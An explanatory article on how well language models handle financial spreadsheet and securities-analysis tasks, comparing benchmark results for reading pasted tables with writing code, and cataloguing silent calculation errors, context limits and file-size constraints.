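# Can Language Models Automate Spreadsheet and Securities Analysis?

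## The analyst's work and two ways a language model can do it

Securities analysts study companies and advise on whether their shares and bonds are worth buying. They do much of this work in spreadsheets, usually in Microsoft Excel, where they add up large files of figures, forecast a company's profits and estimate what the company is worth. A large language model is a program, trained on an enormous amount of text, that takes in text and produces more of it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Software companies now sell versions that work directly on spreadsheets, but people disagree about how much of the analyst's work these can do reliably. Language models solved several famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, but the best of more than 20 AI systems fully passed only 16% of the 101 professional spreadsheet tasks in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets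 Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026).

An analyst's job has many parts. Adding up a column of sales is easier than proving a theorem, so the difficulty must come from other parts of the job.

### What an analyst does

Suppose an analyst follows a chain of shops. The research runs roughly like this:

1. Collect the figures. The chain files a report with the US markets regulator every quarter (form 10-Q) and every year (form 10-K), and the analyst copies revenue, costs and debt out of it. Other figures come from data files, such as a table of sales by shop and month.
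2. Summarise them, for example as total sales per region per year.
3. Build a financial model of the chain, or update the existing one. A financial model is a workbook whose formulas turn assumptions ("sales grow 3% a year") into future profits, debts and cash.
4. Forecast, which means choosing those assumptions.
5. Value the company: work out what the forecast profits or cash are worth today.
6. Write it up, typically with an earnings forecast, a target price for the share and a recommendation to buy, hold or sell.
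7. Defend the view to people who would have chosen other assumptions.

Real analysts do not go through this process just once and in order. The stock analysts studied in Grennan and Michaely's *Artificial Intelligence and High-Skilled Work* (2021) covered an average of 8.5 companies each. They also followed the news, briefed the sales desk, took part in companies' earnings events, met clients and checked facts with industry contacts.

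The US government's occupational database, O*NET OnLine, lists 26 tasks for financial and investment analysts. Several are well suited to a spreadsheet, such as valuing securities and using financial models to assess a transaction, but others can't be done in one, such as inspecting a company's facilities, maintaining client relationships and training junior staff.

The mix of work depends on who employs the analyst. Sell-side analysts work for brokerage firms and write research for the firm's clients. Grennan and Michaely explain that the firm earns money from this research indirectly, through commissions when those clients trade. Buy-side analysts work for investors such as mutual funds and hedge funds, and they "stand to make money when they make good calls", according to *Analyzing Analyst Recommendations*, a guide for investors from the SEC, the US markets regulator. Analysts in investment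 banks are junior staff who prepare deals such as mergers, share issues and large loans. For *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) worked with 502 current and former bankers to build a test from this kind of work. They describe weeks that often reach 100 hours, filled with gathering data, building valuation models and preparing documents for clients. Tasks in the test took bankers five hours on average and up to 21 hours.

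In all these settings, other people take over the workbook. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), a forerunner of the 101-task test, describes how people review a financial model for an acquisition. The analyst's managers open it, dispute assumptions such as whether product A grows at 2% or 5%, enter their own and see how the return changes. The client's staff then do the same. A workbook that gives the right answer but breaks when somebody changes an input is of little use to them.

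Analysts' sources also matter, because a language model can use only the information it is given. *Inside the “Black Box” of Sell‐Side Financial Analysts* (Brown, Call and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 365 sell-side analysts, who rated private conversations with a company's management as more useful for their forecasts than their own primary research or the company's latest 10-K and 10-Q. For recommendations, however, buy-side analysts found those filings more useful than quarterly conference calls or management's own earnings guidance, according to IR Impact's *Inside the black box of analyst decision making* (2014). Both surveys are over a decade old and record what analysts believe helps them, which may not be what makes their forecasts accurate. Still, they suggest that a system working only from public documents has more of the material a buy-side analyst uses than of the material a sell-side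 analyst uses.

### A pivot table and one step more

The summarising task is the simplest to test. Here is a sales file with eight rows.

| Region | Year | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| East | 2024 | 40 |
| East | 2024 | 60 |
| East | 2025 | 70 |
| East | 2025 | 50 |
| West | 2024 | 50 |
| West | 2024 | 30 |
| West | 2025 | 60 |
| West | 2025 | 44 |

A pivot table groups the rows of a table by one or more categories and totals, counts or averages a column within each group. Excel has a built-in tool for it, which Microsoft's *Overview of PivotTables and PivotCharts* recommends for summarising and exploring data. With regions down the side, years across the top and sales added up inside, the eight rows shrink to four numbers:

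| Region | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| East | 100 | 120 |
| West | 80 | 104 |

Suppose a manager wants to know which region grew faster. The pivot table doesn't show growth rates, but we can calculate them from it. East grew by 20/100, or 20%, and West grew by 24/80, or 30%, so West grew faster, even though it sold less in both years. We call this kind of question a pivot-plus-one-step query because it needs a pivot table and then one further operation on it, such as a growth rate, a ranking or a median.

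Questions like this come up often in business, and one misread number can make several parts of the answer wrong. Anyone who misreads West's last figure as 34 instead of 44 gets the wrong total (94), the wrong growth rate (17.5%) and the wrong region.

### Reading the table or writing a program

A language model can get to "West, 30%" by two routes.

The first way is for the model to read the table as text and work out the answer itself. Models read and write in tokens, units of text that are often a short word or part of a number. A person or program must therefore first turn the grid into a line of text, such as "East, 2024, 40; East, 2024, 60". Engineers call this step serialization. The whole line must fit into the context window, the most tokens a model can take in at once. Eight rows take up fewer than a hundred tokens, while a file with several hundred thousand rows takes up millions.

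The model then produces its answer one token at a time. It may write out intermediate sums ("40 + 60 = 100"), which helps as scratch paper helps a person, but it does the arithmetic without a calculator. It has to find every row for West in 2025 and no others, add the values correctly and use the totals to calculate the growth rate. A reader who sees only the final answer can't tell whether the model skipped a row.

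On the second route, code execution, the model writes a program, a computer runs it on the file, and the model reads the output. For the sales file two lines of the programming language Python are enough:

```
totals = table.pivot_table(index="Region", columns="Year", values="Sales", aggfunc="sum")
growth = totals[2025] / totals[2024] - 1
```

The first line builds the pivot table and the second computes both growth rates. The same two lines would work on eight million rows if the computer had enough memory, because the file stays on the computer and the model needs to see only the column names, perhaps a few sample rows, and the result. The arithmetic is as dependable as any other software's, but the model may write a program that adds up the wrong column or compares all of 2024 with only the first nine months of 2025. A second person can at least read the program and run it again. When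 the customer wants a finished workbook, the model also writes Excel formulas, and Excel does the calculating.

The two routes suit different parts of the analyst's job. Code handles summing and the mechanics of a financial model and a valuation, but an assumption such as 3% annual sales growth has to come from elsewhere. Reading a paragraph about a lawsuit in a filing and writing the commentary involve only text. A realistic assignment needs both routes several times.

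That is why most current systems are agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly uses a tool, takes in the result and chooses the next action until it treats the task as finished. Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) tests agents on building the kind of financial model that junior analysts build. The agents worked almost entirely with two tools, one for reading the input files and writing the workbook and one for recalculating and checking it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 used 4.58 million tokens and took about half an hour per task, on tasks that should take a human expert at least five hours.

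A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, files and instructions. Excel add-ins are harnesses, as are coding environments such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Poeltl and colleagues ran the same models in up to four kinds of harness: the vendors' own apps, coding environments, Excel add-ins and a simple harness of their own. For the same model, the share of tasks passed changed drastically between harnesses. The accuracy of the numbers changed much less, at least among the commercial products. A test result therefore applies to a model in a particular harness, and a claim such as "GPT-6 Astra can do this" is incomplete unless it names the harness.

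### How to read a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading the results. Its headline figure depends heavily on how the graders count those results. Lau and colleagues give an unusually clear example because they counted the results of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in several ways.

| What counts | GPT-5.4's result |
|---|---|
| Each grading criterion met, weighted by importance | a little over half |
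| Tasks scoring above a cut-off matched to bankers' "needs light edits" | 16% |
| Tasks above that cut-off in three runs out of three | 13% |
| Tasks with every critical criterion met | 2% |
| Outputs that bankers would send on unchanged | 0% |

(The 16% here has nothing to do with the 16% at the start of this section. The tests, the models and the pass rules all differ.)

The top row shows partial-credit scoring, in which a half-right workbook earns about half the points. This is useful for ranking systems but not for deciding whether to rely on one. Poeltl and colleagues report a partial-credit Score alongside their pass rate, and they warn that an agent could return the input workbook unchanged and still score around 50%, because so many of the criteria concern layout and format. Claude Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code at its highest effort setting, averaged a Score of 90.1 in a test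 where no system passed more than 16% of the tasks. The top result of 76.67% on the Vals AI benchmark is also an average of points earned, so it does not mean that three-quarters of the workbooks were ready to use.

A pass rate depends on the definition of a pass. Poeltl and colleagues pass a workbook only if every final answer is right and it violates very few of the other criteria, of which between 105 and 126 apply to any one task. They allow one violation among the most important criteria and two or three at each of the lower levels, so a workbook with every number correct can still fail. Some criteria cover faults that would worry any manager, such as numbers typed into formulas where a reference to an assumption belongs. Others are closer to house style, such as aligning numbers to the right. The agents received the house style in writing but never saw the list of criteria.

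Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded most of the criteria. When checked against human experts on a sample of 1,152 verdicts, it was right 96.4% of the time but missed 11.1% of the real violations, so the researchers treat their pass rates as upper limits. The 16% measures how far agents fall short of a written professional standard. The researchers report no human baseline, so we don't know how many working analysts would meet that standard on the same tasks, which would be the most useful comparison for a question about automation.

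Average scores also hide differences between types of work. In Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*, a broader test of financial research, the best score was 84.8% on analysing earnings and 34.5% on financial modelling.

If an experienced analyst will review the workbook anyway, partial credit gives a rough idea of how much is already in place. If nobody will review it, only the pass rate matters, preferably measured over repeated runs.

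### From the chat window into Excel

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could not open files or run programs. Users had to paste their tables into the chat, and the model could use only the first route. In July 2023 OpenAI gave paying users Code Interpreter, which let the model write Python and run it on uploaded files. This opened the second route to people who could not program, but they still had to copy the result from the chat window into their own workbook.

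In the third stage, products such as Anthropic's Claude for Excel and OpenAI's ChatGPT for Excel put agents inside the workbook. Yen and colleagues cite these products as evidence that agents can now build whole spreadsheets from a general instruction. Microsoft added repeatable workflows, connections to financial data providers and better tracing of results to its own assistant, Copilot, in June 2026, according to its *Copilot in Excel built for the era of frontier finance* (2026).

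The tests grew along with the products. SpreadsheetBench, from 2024, began with small repairs and edits taken from questions on Excel forums. The reference solutions in the test by Yen and colleagues contain on average about 33 times as many cells as SpreadsheetBench's. An accuracy figure from 2023 or 2024 may therefore describe a different route, a different harness and a far smaller job than one from late 2026. People still use the first route, though, when they paste tables into chat windows, and a model without tools can only read those tables.

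## Answering from a table pasted into the model: file size and accuracy

When someone pastes a table into a chat window, the model has to read it without running a program, and its answers become less accurate as the table gets longer. Accuracy starts to fall long before the table is too long for the context window, and it falls much faster for totals and medians than for questions about a single cell.

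### From grid to text

Much of the meaning in a spreadsheet comes from position and formatting, and converting the sheet to text discards most of that. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the spreadsheets of private-equity funds, which buy companies and sell them years later. A short program writes each row as one line of text, with commas between the cells. Where a cell holds a formula, the program writes the last result that Excel stored, so the model never receives the formula. "$1.2M" becomes "1200000.0". The text includes rows that were hidden in Excel but omits the row numbers and column letters.

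Here is a small invented sheet after such a conversion:

```
Fund,Company,Date bought,Price paid
Fund I,Alder Foods,2019-03-01 00:00:00,120.0
,Birch Labs,2020-07-15 00:00:00,80.0
,Total,,200.0
Fund II,Cedar Rail,2021-01-10 00:00:00,150.0
```

In Excel, a merged cell labelled "Fund I" spanned the rows for both companies and their total, and the total was in bold. In the pasted text, only the first line keeps the label, so the model has to infer that Birch Labs belongs to Fund I. The bold is also lost, so the total looks like one more company. A model that counts it as a company gets an average price of 133.3 for Fund I instead of 100.

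Converting a spreadsheet to comma-separated text also removes fill colours, borders, indentation and column widths. One FinSheet-Bench file marks its funds with tall merged cells and different background colours, and the conversion leaves one label per fund and many commas. Ravnik and colleagues chose comma-separated text because they regard it as the standard way to give tables to language models. A picture of the sheet would keep the colours and borders, but they didn't test one.

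The model receives this text as tokens. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts a Gemini token at about four characters, but financial tables have far fewer characters per token. The largest file in FinSheet-Bench, with 152 companies in eight funds, has about 108,000 characters. That is about 44,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT models (roughly 2.5 characters per token) and 63,000 for Gemini (roughly 1.7).

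In a string that long, a value can be tens of thousands of tokens from its column heading, and the model has to match the two before it can calculate anything.

### How many rows fit

A compact table might take 30 tokens a row. At that rate, the payments file in DABstep, a test of data analysis, would need about 4.1 million tokens for its 138,236 rows. An Excel sheet filled to its limit of 1,048,576 rows would need about 31 million.

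Current models can take in about a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which up to 922,000 can be input. LLM Reference's *Claude Fable Models by Anthropic* lists 1 million for Claude Fable 5.2, and AI Toolbox lists 1,048,576 for Google's Gemini 4 models. Gemini app users may get much less, depending on what they pay.

| Model or plan | Most tokens | Rows that fit, at 30 tokens each |
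|---|---|---|
| Gemini app without a paid plan | 32,000 | about 1,100 |
| Gemini app with Google AI Plus | 128,000 | about 4,300 |
| GPT-6 Astra (input only) | 922,000 | about 30,700 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | about 33,300 |
| Gemini 4 (input and output together) | 1,048,576 | about 35,000 |

The DABstep file is about four times as long as the largest of these context windows. An Excel sheet can have as many rows as Gemini 4's window has tokens, so a full sheet would fit only if each row took up a single token.

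Thirty tokens is also a low estimate. Each company in FinSheet-Bench's largest file takes about 290 GPT tokens, because the sheet has many columns. At that rate GPT-6 Astra could take in about 3,200 companies.

Filling a model's context window is fairly cheap. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and doubles the rate for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens, so the longest possible prompt to GPT-6 Astra costs about $18. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million, so a full window costs about $8. Further questions about the same table can cost far less, because Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for text it has stored from an earlier prompt.

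### Accuracy on private-equity spreadsheets

Plenty of everyday tables do fit. FinSheet-Bench measures how well models answer from a table that they have received whole.

Investors usually see a private-equity fund's spreadsheets under a confidentiality agreement, so Ravnik and colleagues could not publish real ones. They kept the layouts of eight real files, replaced the names and numbers with invented ones and added extra rows. From each file they then made two variants with about a third fewer rows and a changed layout, which gave them 24 files. Every prompt contained one whole file, one question and a brief instruction to answer directly and concisely. The models had no tools. Ten configurations of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each faced about 500 questions. (GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 count twice, with and without their reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate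 steps before it answers.)

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, 82.4%. GPT-5.2 scored 80.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.2%, both with reasoning on. Accuracy varied far more by question type than among these three models.

| Type of question | Example | Top three models | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Has the fund sold company X? | 93.6% | 89.1% |
| Listing | Which companies are in the newest fund? | 93.3% | 85.5% |
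| Filtering | Which funds still own companies? | 84.1% | 70.9% |
| Sorting | List all companies by profit when bought | 79.2% | 37.5% |
| Aggregation | What was the average company worth when bought, per fund? | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| Counting | How many unsold companies does each fund have? | 66.7% | 41.7% |
| Median across funds | What is the median ratio of debt to profit? | 33.3% | 19.6% |

The median question is the closest of these to a pivot-plus-one-step query. The model has to calculate a ratio for each company and then find the median of those ratios. The top three models did this correctly in 23 of 69 attempts, and no model scored above 47.8%.

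Counting was harder than sorting for the top three models. To count a fund's companies, a model must identify where one fund ends and the next begins, and serialization removes most of the visual marks that show this. Ravnik and colleagues think this is the likely cause. The sorting score may also be too high, because their rule-based checks ignored the order of items in a list, even for the question that asked for an ordered list. However, another language model judged most of the answers to that question.

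Accuracy also varied a lot between files. The ten configurations averaged 86.2% on the easiest file and 48.6% on the largest. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both fell to 55% on the largest file even with reasoning on, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82% there, about the same as its overall average. Size alone doesn't explain these differences, since a file with only 34 companies averaged 56.8% and one with about 72 companies across nine funds averaged 49.5%. For the top three models, file length accounted for about 30% of the variation in accuracy between files, and longer files also tended to have more complicated layouts.

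Reasoning mode improved accuracy more than anything else Ravnik and colleagues varied. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 22.8 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 13.6. Without it, GPT-5.2 averaged 106 tokens per answer, which leaves little room to write down the figures for a fund with twenty companies. With it, the average was 1,118. This fits the idea that writing out intermediate steps helps models keep track of figures, but vendors change several things when they switch reasoning on, so the test can't isolate the cause.

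These scores could overstate or understate the accuracy an analyst would get at the end of 2026. The scoring was lenient, since any number within 5% of the right one could count as correct. Ravnik and colleagues warn that a 5% error in a valuation could misrepresent millions, and they say practitioners expect about 97% accuracy from an automated process. But they tried only one text format and one bare prompt, without worked examples or a request to reason step by step, so a user who takes more care might get better answers.

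The models tested are also out of date. The newest of the ten came out in February 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Progress on this test had been fast. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from January 2024, scored 24.8%, partly because six of the 24 files did not fit into its 16,000-token context window. The 82.4% therefore probably understates what the best current models can do with a pasted table. The gap between lookups and calculations may persist in newer models, because it appeared in old and new models from all three companies.

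### Missing rows and unused rows

A model can give a wrong answer because it never had the rows it needed, or because it had them and failed to work out the answer. *TableRouter* (Bolourani, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls having the rows evidence access and working out the answer from them evidence use. In one of its examples, the question is the average price of Toyotas made after 2015, and the table lists 48,213 cars for sale, of which 1,284 qualify. If only some of those 1,284 fit into the prompt, the model can at best calculate the average of a sample, however good it is at arithmetic.

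One study measured how a model's access to a table affects its accuracy. It asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 299 questions about 55 tables of between 10,000 and 186,697 rows. The model answered 9.0% of the questions correctly when it got only the beginning of each table, about 23,000 tokens. It answered 20.1% correctly when it got a much shorter prompt with rows chosen to match the question and summaries of some columns.

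TableRouter adds a calculation outside the model. Software picks the conditions and the operation out of the question ("Toyota", "after 2015", "average"), computes the matching statistics over the full table and puts the results into the prompt. If the question contains no such cue, the software sends relevant rows instead. Prompts averaged under 1,000 tokens, compared with 23,000 for the raw table, and accuracy was much higher, though still only 35.8%.

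Computed statistics don't help with every question. Finding the price of one particular car, for example, requires that car's row. On a separate set of lookups, the same model scored 79.8% when it got selected rows and 64.0% when the software favoured statistics.

To test only the use of evidence, Bolourani and colleagues chose 45 questions and made sure every row needed for the answer was in the prompt. They then repeated the test with the same rows plus the computed statistics.

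| Model | Right answers with rows only | Right answers with rows and statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 of 45 (40.0%) | 36 of 45 (80.0%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 of 45 (37.8%) | 32 of 45 (71.1%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39 of 45 (86.7%) | 42 of 45 (93.3%) |

The 40-point gain for Qwen2.5-7B is less impressive than it looks. Forty-one of the questions asked for a count and four for a sum, so the added statistics could contain the answer outright, leaving the model only to copy it. The middle column is more informative because it shows that two of the models got more than half of these questions wrong, even though they had everything they needed and most questions only required counting.

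All three are small models that many companies can run on their own machines, so their scores don't show how well GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would do. The newest of the three, Qwen3.5-9B, is only slightly larger than the other two but answered more than twice as many questions correctly from the rows alone. That is good evidence that failures of use are becoming less common as models improve, at least for counting.

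Ready-made statistics may help larger models too. The three easiest files in FinSheet-Bench all have summary rows or cells for each fund, such as averages, so a model could copy some answers instead of calculating them. Ravnik and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't fit every file. Average accuracy was only 63.1% on a file that had similar summary rows but covered eight funds and about 101 companies.

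Wang, Gan and Qi (2026), in *TABLEROUTE*, a separate project in spite of its name, show how table length and type of question interact. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B whole tables to read. Average accuracy was 76.3% on tables of up to 2,048 tokens and 63.9% on tables of more than 6,144. The drop depended heavily on what the model had to do:

| Operation | Drop from short to long tables, in points |
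|---|---|
| Find the row before or after another | 7.2 |
| Read off values from a column | 9.8 |
| Sort | 13.3 |
| Filter by a condition | 16.9 |
| Pick the highest or lowest few | 18.1 |
| Count, add up or average | 29.8 |
| Do arithmetic, such as a difference or a ratio | 36.3 |

The arithmetic figure is uncertain because it comes from only 102 questions, compared with 817 for counting, adding up and averaging. The tables described as "long" are small for office spreadsheets, since 6,144 tokens is about 200 short rows.

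Wang and colleagues also worked out how long a table could be while they remained confident that a model's accuracy was within 10 points of its accuracy on short tables. For simple retrieval, the limit was 4,096 to 4,608 tokens (about 140 to 150 lean rows), depending on the model. It was lower for sorting and calculating. These models are much older than current ones, so an analyst shouldn't use 150 rows as a rule today. It is more useful to know that the limit depends on the question, so a table short enough for a lookup can be too long for a total.

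They also classified 200 wrong answers on longer tables that still fit in the context window, sorting each by its first error. In 26%, the model failed to find the necessary rows or cells, even though they were in the prompt. In another 28%, it found the right ones but miscalculated. In the largest group, 31%, it misunderstood the question or the table, for example by using the wrong column.

### Why a longer window is not enough

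A longer context window makes room for rows that don't fit, but it doesn't directly stop the model from overlooking rows or adding them up wrongly. The tests show many such errors in tables that fit easily. FinSheet-Bench's largest file takes up about 6% of a million-token window.

Abhyankar, Chaurasia and colleagues (2025), in *RUST-BENCH*, had already found a similar decline in tables with a lot of prose. Their 2,031 tables list research grants and basketball games and average only 45 rows, but some cells contain whole paragraphs, so the average table runs to about 23,000 tokens. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B all became steadily less accurate as tables grew from 10,000 to 85,000 tokens, even though, as Abhyankar and colleagues point out, such models typically have context windows of 128,000 tokens or more. The decline was sharpest beyond 35,000 to 50,000 tokens. Questions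 about longer tables may also have been harder, since the evidence in them is more scattered, so length may not explain the whole decline.

On these tables, models that wrote programs did worse than models that reasoned in words. GPT-4o-mini got 44.4% of the questions on grants exactly right when it reasoned step by step and 32.8% when it wrote a program, probably because many of the answers were inside paragraphs that the model still had to read.

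Totals suffer more than lookups because an exact total needs every value to be right, while a lookup needs only one. Suppose a model handles each row correctly 99.9% of the time, a rate chosen only for illustration, and its mistakes are independent. It would get an exact total right 86% of the time over 152 rows, 37% of the time over 1,000 rows, and almost never over 10,000 rows. Real mistakes aren't independent, since a model that misses the boundary between two funds misplaces a whole group of rows at once. Still, each extra row is another chance to go wrong, and a longer context window fits more rows without making the model any better at handling each one.

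Models can also read far more than they can write. Writing out intermediate steps seems to help, but OpenAI caps GPT-6 Astra's output at 128,000 tokens, and writing five tokens for each of 30,000 rows would take 150,000. The cap only matters for questions that involve most of the table. A question about a tenth of the rows would take 15,000 tokens at the same rate.

Better models could weaken most of these objections. On the same assumptions, a future model that handled each row correctly 99.9999% of the time would get an exact total over 10,000 rows right 99% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result on the largest FinSheet-Bench file and Qwen3.5-9B's counting suggest that models are getting closer to that accuracy. The four tests did not include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so they don't show how close those models have come.

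To get around the problem, Ravnik and colleagues discuss asking the model for each cell in a separate prompt and letting a program do the calculations. This uses something models already do well, since four of the five best models in their test correctly answered every question about the value of a single named company. For 100 companies and 15 columns, it would take 1,500 prompts and about 30 million tokens, which they estimate would cost roughly $100 per spreadsheet and take over two hours if the prompts ran one after another. Using one prompt per company would cut the number of prompts to about 100. They have not tested either version, and both depend on the model first working out which funds and columns the sheet contains. Even the top models got the number of funds wrong about one time in six.

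## Answering by writing code: what tools solve and what they leave

When a model writes a program instead of reading the table itself, the length of the table mostly stops mattering. But a program can run without an error message and still calculate the wrong thing, and some files are too large or too well protected for the model to access.

### How a model works on a file it never reads in full

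Take the sales file with the regions East and West again, this time in a database. An agent typically works through four steps:

1. It runs a short command that lists the column names, the type of each column and a few rows. Here the output shows that Region is text and that Year and Sales are whole numbers.
2. It writes a program for the question, usually in Python or in SQL, the standard language for querying databases.
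3. The computer runs the program on the whole file.
4. The model reads the output and either answers or changes the program and runs it again.

In SQL, a program that finds the faster-growing region can look like this:

```
SELECT region,
       1.0 * SUM(CASE WHEN year = 2025 THEN sales END)
           / SUM(CASE WHEN year = 2024 THEN sales END) - 1 AS growth
FROM sales
GROUP BY region
ORDER BY growth DESC;
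```

The output is two lines, West 0.30 and East 0.20. The grouping and the two sums do what the pivot table did, and the division is the extra step. The "1.0" is there because many databases drop the fraction when they divide one whole number by another. Without it, both regions would appear to have grown by exactly zero. The model has to read the output to catch this kind of error. Two zeros look suspicious, and the model can then fix the program on its next pass.

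Like the Python version shown earlier, this query would work unchanged on eight million rows, because it doesn't refer to any particular row or to the number of rows.

*TableReasoner* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that is built around this loop and won both parts of a competition in answering questions about tables. Before the model writes any code, the software describes each column by its type, its range and average (or most common categories) and a few random entries. The model adds a guess at what each column name means. The length of this description depends on the number of columns, not rows. The system also matches names in the question to names in the table, so a question about "Mr Harari" leads to the rows for "Yuval Noah Harari".

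The test used 522 questions about real tables, first with the full tables and then with every table cut to its first 20 rows. GPT-4o with ordinary code writing scored 85.4% on the full tables and 83.7% on the short ones, so length made hardly any difference. Models that read the tables as text lost accuracy sharply as the tables grew. The complete system, which adds extra training and a vote among five answers, scored 93.9% on the full tables and 91.8% on the short ones, so table length can't explain the remaining errors.

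### Wrong answers without an error message

A misspelled column name stops the program, and the model gets the error message and tries again. But if the program adds up the wrong rows, it still returns a number, with no error to prompt a correction.

Suppose someone entered West's last figure, 44, in a cell that Excel treats as text. An agent then calculates West's 2025 sales with this formula:

```
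=SUMIFS(C2:C9, A2:A9, "West", B2:B9, 2025)
```

SUMIFS skips text without a warning, so it leaves out the 44 and returns 60 instead of 104. West's growth then comes out as minus 25%, which puts East ahead. Adding up the whole column doesn't reveal the error, because that sum skips the 44 as well. Excel usually marks a number stored as text with a small green triangle, but a program that reads the cell values doesn't receive this mark.

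Python is stricter and normally stops when it has to add a number to a piece of text. A common fix is to convert the column to numbers and turn anything that won't convert into a blank. A plain "44" converts correctly, but "$44" or "44 (est.)" becomes a blank, and the next sum skips it.

Joining two tables can duplicate rows. If an agent adds each region's manager from a second table and West has two managers, the database pairs every West row with both names, which doubles West's sales total.

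An average of averages gives a small region as much weight as a large one. The regions in the sales file are similar in size, so the error is small. If West had a tenth of its actual sales, the average of the two growth rates would still be 25%, but the company would have grown by only 20.7%.

When grouping a table, pandas, a widely used Python library, leaves out rows whose group label is blank unless the code specifies otherwise. Merged cells often cause such blanks, so grouping the earlier private-equity sheet by fund would drop Birch Labs.

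Dates are ambiguous too. The date 03/04/2025 means 3 April in London and 4 March in New York. A program that expects the American order can't read 13/04/2025. If it turns unreadable dates into blanks, it loses every sale made after the 12th of each month, and those days make up about 60% of the year.

| Mistake | Effect on the sales file | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| West's 44 skipped as text | West shrinks by 25% and East wins | Only seven of the eight sales figures count as numbers |
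| West joined to two managers | West seems to outsell East in both years, but its growth is still 30% | 12 rows after the join instead of eight |
| Average of the two growth rates | The company grows by 25% instead of 24.4% | Growth calculated from the grand totals (180 and 224) is different |
| No region label on West's 30 | West grows by 108% | The pivot table adds up to 374 and the column to 404 |
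| Day and month swapped (if the file had full dates) | Sales move to the wrong month or disappear | Every remaining sale falls between the 1st and the 12th |

The second row of the table shows how a partial check can mislead. Someone who confirms only that West grew by 30% would find nothing wrong and then report the wrong region as the larger one.

Each of these checks takes a line or two of code, and an agent can run them itself if its instructions include them or the user requests them. OpenAI advises users to review the code, its output and its assumptions before relying on a result. That advice helps people who can read Python, but many of those who would most like to delegate this work can't read it.

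### Pivot tables and formulas inside Excel

A chat answer of "West, 30%" leaves nothing in the workbook. An agent could also hard-code the answer by typing 30% into a cell where a formula should be, but the cell would still show 30% after the sales changed. A formula updates at once, and a pivot table updates when refreshed. A colleague can trace either one back to its source rows.

Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* describes an assistant that writes formulas, creates charts and pivot tables, and edits the workbook directly. Users can ask for a plan first or keep the whole exchange in the chat pane. Copilot runs on models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

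Anthropic says Claude for Excel can sort, filter and edit pivot tables, trace errors to their source and cite the cells behind an answer. Anthropic still listed pivot tables as a missing feature in October 2025. The add-in can't run macros (small programs stored in a workbook) or create data tables, which recalculate a model under many assumptions. OpenAI recommends ChatGPT for Excel for understanding unfamiliar workbooks, updating models when inputs change and running scenarios.

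The products need a way to calculate the formulas they write. Sigurðarson (2026) explains in *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* that many agents write Excel files with the Python library openpyxl, which can store a formula but can't calculate its result. New formula cells hold no values until other software recalculates the file, so an agent that reads back its own totals finds blanks. The limitation is real, though Sigurðarson's company, GRID, has an interest in stressing it because it sells calculation software that solves the problem. An add-in that works in an open workbook can leave the calculation to Excel.

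All three vendors tell users to check the results. Anthropic advises against using Claude for Excel in audit-critical calculations that nobody verifies. The ChatGPT add-in's listing on Microsoft Marketplace warns of unintended edits. Microsoft advises users not to rely on Copilot for decisions in finance, although in June 2026 it promoted Copilot to finance teams for closing the books and building valuation models. These warnings protect the vendors, but users can't tell from them how often mistakes happen.

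### File sizes, memory and permissions

The program can only process a file it has access to. A row such as "East,2024,40" takes up 13 characters in a plain text file, including the line break, so eight million such rows take up 104 megabytes, which is more than ChatGPT or the Gemini app accepts.

| Where the data go | Limit | Rows of 13 characters | Rows of 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | about 50 MB per spreadsheet | 3.8 million | 500,000 |
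| Claude, with code execution | 30 MB per file | 2.3 million | 300,000 |
| Gemini app | 100 MB per file | 7.7 million | 1 million |
| One Excel sheet | 1,048,576 rows | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

The ChatGPT limit, from OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, varies with the size of each row. Paying users can upload up to 80 files every three hours, and free users three a day. Gemini accepts up to ten files in one prompt, according to Google's *Upload & analyze files in Gemini Apps*.

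Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude* lists a limit of 500 MB per file in a chat, but Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* lists a limit of 30 MB for files that Claude works on with code. Claude accepts Excel files only when code execution is on, so 30 MB is the safer limit for an analyst to plan around.

Excel's row limit matters most for agents working inside Excel. When a text file has more rows than fit on a sheet, Excel loads only those that fit, so an agent working there would leave the rest out of its totals. In early 2025 Microsoft said Copilot had its own limit of two million cells per table, but the current help page doesn't list one.

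Memory and time impose further limits. Pandas normally loads a whole file into memory, where it can take up several times its size on disk. Anthropic limits how much storage Claude's programs can use and how long a task can run. A program can get round a memory limit by reading the file in pieces. This works for totals, which can be added up across the pieces, but not for medians, because the median of the pieces' medians is generally not the overall median. A pivot-plus-one-step query that ends in a median therefore needs a different method on a file too large to load at once.

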